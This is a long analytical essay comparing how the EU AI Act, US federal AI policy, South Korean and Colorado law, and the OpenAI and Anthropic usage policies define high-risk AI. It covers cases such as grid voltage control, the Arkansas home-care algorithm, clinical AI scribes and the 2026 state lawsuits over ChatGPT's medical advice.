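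The evidence of duplication is weaker than one might expect. The same amending regulation also states that the AI Act complements product laws "without duplicating them", since it deals with problems specific to AI, such as bias and unpredictable behaviour. The Commission's draft guidelines explain how a manufacturer can meet both laws within a single compliance framework. Ståhl and Romani also argue that the Act already had ways to avoid double work. Still, the industry's complaint has some merit, because a manufacturer allowed to use one combined assessment may not find an assessor qualified to carry it out.

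Lawmakers chose a narrower remedy for products that remain in Section A. The Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 which of the Act's duties it can limit because the law specific to a product protects people at least as well. The same approach might have worked for machinery, and it would have left the Act's duties in place wherever machinery law had no equivalent.

Ståhl and Romani object that nobody yet knows how completely the Commission will transfer the safeguards. Meanwhile, manufacturers can follow standards written for the AI Act, but the two trade unionists point out that a standard can't create a protection the law doesn't require. They want the Commission to finish the transfer well before August 2028.

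Their worry about completeness is better founded than their worry about the wait. The AI Act's duties for lifts and medical devices also start on 2 August 2028, so machinery won't be behind if the Commission meets its deadline. Workers will get these protections a year later than originally planned, but because of the general delay rather than the move to Section B. If the Commission is late, AI rules will cover lifts but not forklifts, because the Act's duties no longer apply to machinery by default.

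The list of requirements to carry over also omits Article 26, which sets out the duties of organisations that use high-risk AI. Under that article, an employer has to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. Machinery law mainly regulates manufacturers, so it isn't an obvious place for such a duty. Unless other EU or national law imposes a similar duty, the forklift driver may lose the right to be told about the new brake before it is used, though the brake itself may be better tested.

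### Later dates and unfinished guidance

The amendment also delayed the high-risk duties. They now apply to the uses listed in Annex III, which include critical infrastructure, from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. They apply to AI in products from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027.

Some products will be exempt from the duties for longer. If a company has sold at least one unit of a type before the relevant date, it can keep selling that type without meeting the new duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. An overheating detector that first goes on sale in July 2028 could be sold for years without meeting them. This spares companies from recertifying old designs, but it could discourage a manufacturer from replacing an old model with a better one.

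Lawmakers delayed the duties partly because the supporting documents were late. The Commission was due to publish its classification guidelines by 2 February 2026, but the draft came out only on 19 May. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that this delay helped speed the amendment's passage, and that more than 110 EU-based businesses were among those who lobbied for a two-year pause. The consultation on the draft ran until 23 July, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. The Commission doesn't seem to have adopted a final version by early December. The draft is still the best indication of how regulators will read the Act, but it predates the amendment's entry into force and needs updating on machinery.

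In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the delay solves very little. She thinks that the Act overregulates, that its requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, and that the amendment's changes are "more cosmetic than real". The standards, which are supposed to suit sectors as different as healthcare and law enforcement, are unfinished, and too few notified bodies can assess a product under several laws at once. Companies that didn't know which rules applied to them in 2026 may therefore be just as unsure in 2028.

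Raposo sees this as more than a contest between industry and the public, because she thinks rules that are too complicated to apply consistently don't protect people's rights and favour companies that can afford more lawyers. The disputes about optimisers support her view, since a small boiler company could spend a lot of money finding out whether its fuel-saving software is a safety component.

But she underestimates how much of the amendment is substantive. Moving machinery to Section B changes which law a forklift maker has to follow, which is why the ETUC opposes it. Raposo's complaint about standards doesn't show that the requirements themselves are excessive. Requiring logs for an emergency brake seems modest, since without them nobody could work out why it failed.

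### Voltage control on the power grid

The Act covers infrastructure separately from products, because a power grid, for example, isn't sold as a certified product. Annex III, which mostly concerns uses that affect people's rights, also covers AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. This AI can be high-risk even if no notified body is involved.

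McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft guidelines, lists a further condition that the operator must be a "critical entity", an organisation that a national authority has named under the EU's infrastructure directive. The same AI could therefore be high-risk at a large utility but not at a smaller one. The firm adds that the exemption in Article 6(3) for preparatory and other minor tasks will rarely apply, because AI that directly protects infrastructure does more than a minor task.

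Recital 55, in the explanatory text at the start of the Act, describes safety components of infrastructure more narrowly than Article 3(14) does. Under the recital, these components directly protect the infrastructure, or people and property, but are "not necessary in order for the system to function". The recital's examples are systems that monitor water pressure and systems that control fire alarms in data centres. It excludes AI used only for cybersecurity.

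The recital describes a safety component as something the system can function without, which fits a fire alarm in a data centre. In *Being Accountable is Smart*, Volkova, Anapyanova and colleagues (2024) argue that this description doesn't suit a power grid. An AI system that controls voltage or frequency keeps the grid working by holding it within safe limits, so removing the controller would end both the protection and normal operation. Read literally, the recital excludes the controller because the grid can't function without it. A fire alarm would then be subject to the Act's high-risk duties, but AI that could black out a country would not. Blackouts on that scale do happen, as in Spain and Portugal in 2025.

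Volkova and colleagues trace the problem to the old Machinery Directive, which described safety components in similar terms. On many machines, a guard or an emergency stop is separate from the part that does the work. They proposed additional rules for the electricity sector and expect the status of voltage and frequency control to remain unclear until those rules exist.

There are good arguments that the Act covers such a controller anyway. A recital helps to interpret a law but can't override its articles, and Article 3(14) includes any component whose failure endangers people. A long blackout endangers patients who depend on ventilators at home, for example. The 2026 amendment strengthens this reading, because under Article 6(1b) AI is a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, with no exception for essential components.

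The Commission's examples don't strictly follow the recital either. The Commission treats AI that monitors traffic and adjusts traffic lights as high-risk, though a junction with traffic lights can hardly work as intended if nothing controls them. It excludes AI that forecasts grid imbalances because the link to harm isn't direct, even though a bad forecast could affect stability. A voltage controller acts on the grid, so its link to harm is much more direct. The better reading is that AI for voltage control is high-risk if a critical entity uses it. But the Commission's examples don't include voltage or frequency control, and a supplier could still cite the recital to argue that the duties don't apply.

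Two other examples are so similar that an operator could describe the same software as either one. Both involve AI that looks for anomalies in grid data. According to McCann FitzGerald, this AI is high-risk if it monitors critical functions such as grid stability or shutdown procedures. The European Commission's description adds that it supports people's decisions about those functions. But the Commission also concludes that AI that looks for anomalies so that an operator can check them "lacks a direct safety function".

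The Commission also excludes AI that warns a control centre of an impending outage. One reason is that a false warning wouldn't cause an outage, which is true, but a missed warning is the greater danger. Its better reason is that the AI is only one of several precautions and the grid can run safely without it. That may be true when a utility installs the system, but the utility should classify the system again if the control room later cuts staff or drops other checks because the warnings have been so reliable.

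## High-risk and high-impact AI when rights are counted beside safety

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists both AI that protects a power grid and AI that ranks job applicants as high-risk. A bad ranking doesn't physically injure anyone, but it can keep a qualified person out of work. US federal policy and South Korean law also combine physical danger and harm to people's rights in one category. Colorado's law covers only decisions about people, such as who gets a loan.

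### Jobs, credit and benefits in Annex III

Only one of Annex III's eight areas, critical infrastructure, is mainly about physical danger. The others are biometrics, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Within each area the Act lists particular uses, such as:

- AI that filters job applications, helps decide promotions and dismissals, or monitors workers' performance;
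- AI that assesses whether people are creditworthy, unless it only detects fraud;
- AI that public authorities use to judge who is eligible for essential benefits and services, including healthcare, or to reduce or reclaim them;
- AI that helps the police assess the reliability of evidence or, within limits, the risk that someone will offend.

Unlike safety components, these uses can be high-risk without a protective purpose or a dangerous failure. Software that ranks applicants is high-risk even if it is very accurate, because so much depends on the decision. Software that scores applicants or borrowers rarely qualifies for the exemption for minor tasks, because it usually profiles people.

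The Act sets core duties for all high-risk AI and adds others suited to decisions about people. Public bodies, and companies that use AI to score borrowers or to price life and health insurance, must assess how a high-risk system could affect fundamental rights before they first use it. People can also ask for an explanation of the AI's role in a decision that significantly affects them. Neither duty applies to AI in critical infrastructure.

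The two kinds of harm overlap even within the list. AI that ranks emergency calls is in the same area as credit scoring, although a mistake in the ranking could kill a caller within minutes.

### How two American categories became one

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets management rules for US federal agencies. In March 2024, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10) created two categories of AI.

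AI was "safety-impacting" if its output produced an action, or served as a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect the safety of people, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. Safety was defined broadly and included harassment, mental health and election integrity. AI was "rights-impacting" if its output served as a principal basis for a decision about a particular person or organisation that had a legal or similarly significant effect on their civil rights, equal opportunities or access to critical government services.

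Agencies had to test both kinds in realistic conditions, assess their impact, get an independent review, and keep monitoring them. For rights-impacting AI, they also had to check for differences in performance between demographic groups, consult the communities affected, tell people about decisions that went against them, and offer an appeal and a way to opt out where feasible. One use could belong to both categories. The healthcare entry, which includes allocating care under public insurance, appears word for word on both lists of examples.

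In April 2025, OMB merged the rights and safety categories into one, "high-impact AI", in memorandum M-25-21. OMB defines this as AI whose output serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on interests such as civil rights, access to jobs and credit, government services, health and safety, or critical infrastructure. It also presumes that 15 kinds of use are high-impact, including safety-critical functions of infrastructure and decisions about benefits.

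All high-impact uses now have the same minimum requirements, so agencies must offer appeals, "when appropriate", even for uses that had been classed only as safety-impacting. But agencies no longer have to offer an opt-out from AI in normal operation, notify everyone who receives an adverse decision, or compare performance between demographic groups. They must still record in the impact assessment how they plan to deal with effects such as unlawful discrimination.

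Both 2024 definitions already contained the phrase "principal basis", which commentators often describe as new in the 2025 definition. The more important change in 2025 was to the list of presumed uses. In 2024, a listed use was presumed to be covered if the AI would "control or significantly influence" the outcome. Only the agency's chief AI officer could decide otherwise, after a written risk assessment, and had to report the decision to OMB. Under the 2025 version, the presumption applies only if the AI serves as a principal basis, and another suitable official can document an exception and notify the chief AI officer.

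Suppose a model gives a caseworker a fraud score alongside a claimant's file. The score may well influence the decision, which was enough to trigger the 2024 presumption. Under the 2025 policy, the agency can argue that the file is the real basis for the decision and the score merely informs it.

In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, Kupor (2026), the head of the federal personnel office, writes that AI used to summarise applicants' documents is usually not a principal basis for a hiring decision if an official independently reviews the underlying record and decides on that evidence. If officials simply ratify the output, the use is high-impact, regardless of the written procedure.

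The distinction is sensible, but an outsider would struggle to check it. An official with 300 applications can write a plausible reason on each without reading much beyond the summary. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the 2024 policy, told FedScoop that it is much easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process. Her test would cover many more uses, including some trivial ones, but an agency would find it harder to argue that a use isn't covered.

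### Did the new policy shrink the category?

Federal agencies other than the military and the intelligence agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI uses, so their reports from before and after the change can be compared. The 2024 figures below come from OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025), and those for 2025 come from Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026).

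| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses reported individually | 2,133 | 3,611 |
| Uses flagged as risky | 351 (rights- or safety-impacting) | 445 (high-impact) |
| Share flagged | 16.5% | 12.3% |
| Share flagged, leaving out NASA | 16.6% | 13.9% |

The number of flagged uses rose by 94, while their share fell by about four percentage points. The new policy can't account for all of that fall. NASA went from 18 reported uses to 425, mainly because it began to include research, and only one of the 425 is high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Without NASA, the share fell by less than three points.

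The result also depends on which 2024 count one uses. MeriTalk's *Feds Double AI Use Cases in 2024 to 1,700* reported 227 flagged uses in the first count, from December 2024, and Government Executive gives the total as 1,757. An analyst who started from that share, 12.9 percent, would find almost no change. The later count is better because it includes agencies' updates, but the difference shows how much the figures depend on which agencies had filed by a given date.

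Other reporting rules could have pushed the share up. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) let agencies report collectively on 20 common uses, such as transcribing meetings and drafting documents. This kept many harmless uses out of the individual count.

Following the same uses from one year to the next gives a better test. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) matched more than 1,000 by agency and name. Of the 207 flagged in 2024, 175 kept a flag and 32 lost it, while eight others gained one. The net fall was

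(32 − 8) / 207 ≈ 12 percent.

In at least 17 of the 32 cases, or about 8 percent of the uses flagged in 2024, the agency's reason was that the AI was not a principal basis for a decision. The 32 included nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice, and the downgraded uses included tools that help FBI field offices sort threats.

So the new policy probably took some uses out of the category, but the matched data don't suggest that the category collapsed. They also don't prove that the policy caused the changes, because an agency could have changed how a system worked or reinterpreted wording already in the 2024 definition. The matched data exclude uses that first appeared in 2025. FedScoop found 110 uses that agencies had presumed to be high-impact and then ruled out. If all of them had kept the label, the high-impact share would have been 15.4 percent, though agencies could also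 rule out uses under the 2024 policy.

Labelling a use high-impact also doesn't guarantee protection. Brookings found that more than 85 percent of the high-impact uses in full operation lacked some of the required information about managing risks. The 2025 form records only whether a use is high-impact, so the total doesn't show how many uses could injure someone and how many could wrongly refuse a benefit. Veterans Affairs accounts for nearly half of the 445, and its entries include both a tool that summarises clinical data and a voice bot for call centres.

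### South Korea and Colorado

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, also uses the term "high-impact AI" but defines it differently. The term means AI that could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights and is used in a listed area, according to the *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The listed areas include nuclear facilities, drinking water and transport, as well as hiring, loans, student assessment and decisions about eligibility for public services.

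A company first checks whether its system is used in one of these areas, then judges how serious the effect or risk could be. *AI Basic Act Guideline Commentary Series (3)* (2025), by the law firm Bae, Kim & Lee, explains that this judgment depends on the importance of the right or interest at stake and how far the AI raises the risk to it. A company that can't decide may ask the science ministry to confirm the classification.

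Operators of high-impact AI have to tell users about it, manage its risks, make its results explainable, provide human oversight and keep records. For at least the first year, the ministry will mostly hold off on investigations and fines, except in cases of serious social harm. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* gives loss of life and human-rights violations as examples. Korean civil society groups had already called the regulation "virtually non-existent" when they saw the draft decree in November 2025, while industry complained that it would make Korean AI less competitive (Lee, 2025, *Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash over limited scope*).

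Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act before the law took effect. The act covered "high-risk" systems that were a "substantial factor" in "consequential decisions". Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) describes it as modelled on the EU's approach but with a narrower idea of risk. The replacement, SB 26-189, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026, covers automated technology that "materially influence[s]" decisions about jobs, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare, education and essential government services.

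The replacement no longer requires companies to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026) or to assess their systems' impact every year. It keeps duties on transparency and records, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation (ArentFox Schiff, *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*). It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

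| | How much the AI must contribute | Is physical danger a separate ground? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Annex III | Its maker intends it for a listed use, beyond minor tasks | Yes | Duties start in December 2027 |
| US federal agencies | A principal basis for the decision or action | Yes | Minimum requirements apply since April 2026 |
| South Korea | Use in a listed area, with a possible significant effect | Yes | In force, with most penalties deferred |
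| Colorado | Materially influences the decision | No | Due to start in January 2027 |

The caseworker's fraud score would probably be covered in Colorado, because it influences the decision, but might escape the US federal category.

### Is harm to rights a safety matter?

People who favour a broad definition of safety point to how bad the harm can be. Someone who wrongly loses disability benefits may also lose their home, which is worse than many of the injuries safety engineers work to prevent. Leveson defines safety as freedom from losses that stakeholders find unacceptable, which can include such losses. Dobbe applies Leveson's ideas to AI in public organisations as well as in machines. In *From Plane Crashes to Algorithmic Harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) interviewed 30 industry practitioners and concluded that two methods of hazard analysis could bring structure to work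 on social and ethical risks, though fast-moving companies would find them hard to adopt.

The National Academies limit safety to physical harm. They treat wider concerns such as fairness as serious but outside the scope of their study, and describe the debate about those concerns as "less well defined". The UK government made a similar distinction in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

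Neither body argued that the law should ignore harm to rights, but there is a practical argument for keeping rights and safety in separate categories. Safety engineers work backwards from an event that everyone agrees must not happen, such as a crash. They have no special training in judging whether a rule for distributing benefits is lawful or fair, and few civil rights lawyers can assess a reactor's shutdown system. If the categories were merged, an agency could give both jobs to whichever team it already has.

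The point about identifiable accidents holds for only some harms to rights. If an agency stops a man's benefits because it has confused him with someone else, that is a definite event, and an investigator can trace its causes. Discrimination may leave no such event. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 equally qualified women apply for jobs, and a model picks 100 of the men and 80 of the women for interview. No single rejection looks wrong, and nobody can say which women should have had an interview. An investigator who reviewed the cases one by one could miss the problem, which is why the 2024 requirement to compare groups mattered.

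### The algorithm that cut home care in Arkansas

In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm to set disabled people's hours of home care under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Nurses had previously used their own judgement. Now an assessor went through a long questionnaire, and the algorithm put each person in a group with a fixed allowance. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32, as Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018. A lawsuit revealed that the software did not properly account for diabetes and cerebral palsy. The errors mostly lowered people's hours.

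The Arkansas Supreme Court's 2017 decision in a related case records patients' reports that, after the cuts, they went without food, stayed in soiled clothes, missed treatments and faced a higher risk of falling. These are physical harms, so the case is a safety matter even under the National Academies' definition, although their study concentrates on machines such as vehicles and robots. Anyone who classified the algorithm under "benefits" and checked it only for unfairness would have missed the most urgent danger.

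The hazard is that someone who can't eat or turn over alone has no carer when they need one. Ordinary safety methods would have helped. The state could have run the algorithm alongside the nurses for a few months and investigated every large difference, or kept each person's old hours until a nurse had visited. Either precaution would probably have exposed the mistake about cerebral palsy.

But correct software would still have cut some people's hours, because the state had chosen a formula with fixed allowances. A safety analysis can show which allowances leave people in danger, but it can't determine how to divide a limited budget among everyone who needs care. In 2018 a state judge struck down the system because Arkansas had not given the public proper notice of the change, a legal problem that a specialist in administrative law was much more likely to spot than a safety engineer.

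A case from Michigan is harder to reconcile with the narrow view. Between 2013 and 2015, the state's unemployment agency used software that automatically accused people of fraud. The state demanded heavy penalties and seized wages and tax refunds. When the agency later reviewed 22,427 cases that the software had decided alone, it found no fraud in about 93 percent. A strictly physical definition excludes this case because the direct harm was financial, yet checking even ten accusations by hand would almost certainly have revealed the problem.

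Testing, monitoring and a way to stop the system help against harm to both safety and rights, and a law can require them without calling every wrongful decision a safety failure. The law still needs separate duties for problems that safety methods don't address, such as discrimination and missing explanations. The 2024 US policy was better on this point than its replacement because it listed the allocation of care under both safety and rights. A federal agency using AI to allocate care therefore had to plan for physical danger, compare results across groups and offer appeals.

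But neither US policy would have protected Dobbs. Both apply to federal agencies, and the 2024 version explicitly didn't require them to impose its practices on the programmes they fund. Both also exclude software that follows only rules written by people, which probably describes the Arkansas algorithm. Losing 24 hours of care a week is just as dangerous for a patient when an official wrote the formula as when a model learned it.

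## General-purpose AI, intended purpose and actual use

Most product law classifies a product by its intended purpose, meaning the use that the maker states on the label, in the instructions and in advertisements. For example, a scalpel is a medical device because its maker sells it for surgery, while a kitchen knife that can make the same cut is not. General-purpose AI is hard to classify this way because the same model can draft a discharge letter, explain a blood test or tell factory staff why a pump is vibrating, and its developer may have stated none of these uses.

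### Why product law starts with the maker's purpose

A regulator has to classify a product before anyone has used it, when the maker's plans are the best evidence of how people will use it. A stated purpose also makes testing possible. The maker of a sepsis tool can gather records from its intended patients and count the tool's mistakes, but nobody can assemble a representative sample of everything people might ask a chatbot. Most people would also think it fair to hold a knife maker responsible for a blade that snaps, but not for injuries to a customer who uses the knife for surgery on himself.

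The EU's highest court applied the rule strictly in 2012. BioSemi sold a system for recording electrical activity in the brain, which it said was not for medical use. A competitor, Brain Products, argued that the system was a medical device because of what it measured. The court held that such equipment is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. This is reasonable for laboratory equipment that few people own, but it gives an odd result when a maker disclaims a use that millions of its customers have adopted.

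The FDA may infer a product's intended purpose from its design, its advertising or what sales staff tell customers, as well as from its label. But under a rule the agency revised in 2021, it doesn't treat the maker of a device already cleared for one use as intending another solely because the maker knows that doctors use the device that way.

The EU AI Act also starts from intended purpose. Makers have to plan for reasonably foreseeable misuse only if the intended purpose makes the system high-risk. If someone else gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose, Article 25 makes them its legal provider. A hospital that set up an ordinary chatbot to rank emergency patients would therefore take on a provider's duties, including those on training data it has never seen. The hospital would have these duties because of how it uses the model, even though the developer is the one that knows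 how the model works.

### Note-taking software in clinics

An AI scribe transcribes a consultation. In most products, a language model then writes up the transcript as a clinical note, and some products also propose tests or treatments. British and American rules treat these functions differently.

| What the software does | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| Writes down what people said | Unlikely to be a medical device | Not a device if it only keeps records |
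| Turns the conversation into a clinical summary | Likely to be a device if it uses generative AI | Probably not a device, unless it is meant to analyse the record for diagnosis or treatment |
| Suggests a diagnosis, test or treatment | A device | A device, unless it meets the FDA's criteria for decision support |

The British entries follow April 2025 guidance from NHS England, which runs England's health service. The American entries apply the 21st Century Cures Act, which exempts software that serves as a patient record as long as nobody intends it to interpret that record for medical purposes.

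Suppose a patient says she stopped taking her blood thinner in March. If the summary leaves out "stopped", the next doctor may not realise she is at risk of a stroke. A program that only transcribes can do similar harm by transcribing "fifteen milligrams" as "fifty". The law exempts transcription because its purpose is clerical, even though its errors can cause harm. Any of the three functions could be safety-critical under Diemert and Weber's definition, which requires only that a function contribute to an accident.

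The British position is still defensible because a summariser selects what to leave out, and an omission is harder to notice than a garbled word. The American position is also defensible, since the clinician was in the room and can check the note against memory, which is better evidence than most reviewers of AI output have. That check is weaker if the clinician approves 20 notes at the end of the day.

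Medical device status may make only a limited difference to how AI scribes are controlled. NHS England has asked suppliers of AI scribes that produce summaries for at least Class I status, the lowest class, in which makers generally certify their own products. A doctor can also get much the same summary by pasting a transcript into an ordinary chatbot, which has no stated clinical purpose and so no manufacturer responsible for it as a medical device.

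A product's intended purpose can also change after a hospital has bought it. If the supplier of a transcription tool adds suggested diagnoses in an update, the hospital now has a different kind of product, which nobody there decided to buy. Hospitals probably need a contract term that requires suppliers to announce such changes and leave the new function off until someone has assessed it.

### Chatbots that people ask about their health

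OpenAI announced in January 2026 that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness. In the same announcement, it introduced ChatGPT Health, which lets users connect their medical records, and said the product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. In its advice on responsible use, OpenAI tells people that ChatGPT "is not a licensed professional" and that they should check important health decisions with a qualified expert.

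Someone who describes chest pain and asks whether to call an ambulance is seeking a diagnosis, regardless of the disclaimer in the announcement. The FDA's exemption for decision support applies only to advice for health professionals, so it couldn't cover the chatbot's answer. Whether the chatbot is a medical device therefore depends almost entirely on how much weight a regulator gives the disclaimer.

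At this scale even rare errors affect many people. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of those 230 million people has one conversation a week and that one conversation in 100,000 contains advice that could seriously injure someone. That makes

230,000,000 / 100,000 = 2,300

dangerous conversations a week. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate was no higher than this, a developer would need about 300,000 representative test conversations without a single dangerous answer. That is feasible for a large company, but no device regulator has required it for a chatbot without a medical purpose.

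On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own states' courts. They allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to kill themselves or hurt others, and that OpenAI misled the public into thinking it tested the product adequately, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Iowa's petition accuses the company of failing to provide proper warnings or restrictions, as Opsahl (2026) reports in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*. It cites a suit by parents whose teenage son died after taking a combination of drugs that they say the chatbot told him was safe.

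OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it would keep adding safeguards with experts' help. It also said it wanted to work with states on industry-wide rules, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The company had introduced a version for teenagers in August, and Fortune notes that the incidents in the lawsuits may all have happened before then. The states answer that the current version may be no less dangerous. OpenAI's published reply is mainly about young users and doesn't separately address medical advice to adults.

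The states rely on consumer protection law, which applies whether or not a product is a medical device. They have to show that OpenAI misled or harmed consumers, not that it intended ChatGPT to diagnose anyone.

Some private plaintiffs argue instead that OpenAI practised medicine without a licence. A Florida man says ChatGPT's advice nearly killed him (CBS News, *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*). Another case concerns advice on treatment for a man's mental health (CBS News, *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*). In a third, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure drug that kept her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). If it did, ChatGPT was doing a doctor's job in that conversation, and a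 licensing law based on conduct can apply even though OpenAI never stated a medical purpose.

These remain allegations. Lawsuits also arise from the worst outcomes, so they can't show how often the chatbot gives bad advice, or how many people saw a doctor in time because of it. A bigger weakness of both legal routes is that they start after somebody has been hurt. Device law requires a company to find the errors before it sells the product. A consumer fraud case has no equivalent requirement, although a settlement could require testing in future.

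### What OpenAI and Anthropic treat as high-risk

Developers write definitions of their own. Both OpenAI and Anthropic revised their usage policies, the rules that customers accept, in the autumn of 2026.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid customers from automating "high-stakes actions in sensitive areas" without human review. Such actions materially affect someone's rights, safety, access to essential services or similar interests. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in force since 12 November, defines one category for recommendations about individuals in listed areas and another for physical actions that equipment takes based on a model's output without human approval.

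| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Areas for advice and decisions | 12 examples, including medicine, jobs, credit, housing, critical infrastructure and product safety components | 11 areas, including diagnosis and treatment, jobs, credit, housing and public benefits |
| Physical equipment | No separate category | Six kinds, including vehicles near people, hazardous materials, devices that treat the body, safety systems and industrial plant |
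| What customers must do | Have a human review the action | Have a qualified person review the advice or decision, and tell the individual that AI was involved; for equipment, provide human control and independent limits |
| Licensed advice | No tools that give others tailored advice needing a licence, unless a licensed professional is suitably involved | The reviewer must hold a licence where the law requires one |
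| Police work | Only with OpenAI's approval | No decisions, or suggestions for decisions, in law enforcement or criminal justice |

Both companies also ban work on weapons and attacks on other people's computer systems.

Anthropic's rules for equipment, which its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) lists among the changes, are the most like safety engineering. For the chemical vessel, a qualified person would have to be able to watch a Claude model running the catalyst valve and stop it at any time. The equipment would have to stop or hold a safe state if that person stepped in or the connection to Anthropic failed. Limits on temperature and pressure would have to come from the equipment itself or from a controller that doesn't depend on the model, such as the plain thermostat that cuts off the catalyst. According to the policy, these controls don't replace certification under vehicle, aviation,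 medical device or machinery law.

OpenAI's rule is shorter and in one respect stricter. Nobody can review a valve command every second, so a customer who took the human review requirement literally couldn't let a model run the vessel's shutdown function. That may be the right result, given what engineers can currently show about learned components, but OpenAI doesn't explain how review should work for equipment that has to act in real time.

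Anthropic's exclusions matter as much as its lists. It excludes software that monitors equipment without controlling it, so a model that alerts operators when a vessel is overheating is not subject to the requirements for physical actions. Under the EU AI Act, the same model would probably be a safety component. Anthropic also excludes internal drafting and summarising that isn't the final recommendation, which seems to exempt most clinical scribes, including those NHS England would expect to be medical devices.

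The definitions can differ widely for police work. The EU lists AI that helps police assess the reliability of evidence as high-risk and allows it with safeguards. OpenAI requires police to get its approval first. Anthropic allows police to use its models for legal research and analysis, but not to suggest whom they should investigate or charge. If a police force switched supplier, a permitted use could become forbidden even though the law and the danger had not changed.

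Neither policy does much about a person who asks a chatbot about their own chest pain. OpenAI's clause concerns people who build or offer tools that advise *others*. An earlier version ruled out tailored advice that requires a license unless a professional was involved, which Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes as a way to shift responsibility to users. Anthropic requires a qualified person to review medical advice before a customer delivers it to an individual, but when the individual is the customer, no such review takes place. A clinic that builds a symptom checker on either company's model therefore has to involve a professional, while the company's own chatbot can answer the same patient directly. The policies bind customers, so a company that wants to limit its own product has to do so through training and design.

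These are private definitions, and the companies can change them when they like. In 2025, Anthropic specified that its high-risk requirements covered only outputs that reach consumers, but the current requirements also cover an employer's use of AI to set a worker's shifts. OpenAI reserves the right to make exceptions for particular partners, and Anthropic may adjust its restrictions for some government customers. The main penalty for a customer who breaks the rules is losing access to the model.

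Enforcement is also difficult because a developer sees the text going in and out of its model but not what happens in the clinic, so it can't easily tell whether a nurse reviewed a recommendation. Until October 2022, OpenAI's customers had to submit their applications and wait for approval, and until that November they had to register them, according to the change log in its policies. Restoring individual review would be hard now that so many companies build on these models, but OpenAI could still do it for the few that connect one to a ventilator.

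The policies are still useful because they apply in countries that have no AI law, and Anthropic's independent limits are good engineering advice wherever the equipment is. The policies could also become evidence against a developer. If it has set detailed conditions for medical uses, it will find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen those uses.

### Is developing frontier AI a safety-critical industry?

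Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models. If developing them is a safety-critical industry, the developers' own work needs safety rules, in addition to any rules for the clinics and factories that use the models. The EU has moved towards this view. Its Code of Practice, which helps developers of general-purpose models comply with the AI Act, includes commitments on managing systemic risk, the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) compares three of the Code's measures with best practice in "other safety-critical industries". The word "other" implies that frontier AI is a safety-critical industry, but the wording alone is little reason to classify it that way.

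The argument that frontier AI development is a safety-critical industry depends on three premises: an industry is safety-critical if its systems could cause serious harm when they fail, frontier models could cause such harm, and the harm can come from the developer's work as well as the customer's.

The definition of the industry is the usual one, and it sets a low bar.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, find that frontier systems meet Knight's definition "in some deployment contexts". That qualification matters because the same model may be harmless in another use. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this point in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). One of their examples is a scam email, whose text can look just like ordinary business correspondence. The danger is in the attachment or the linked website, which the model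 that wrote the text never processes, so testing the model alone could not settle whether its output was harmful.

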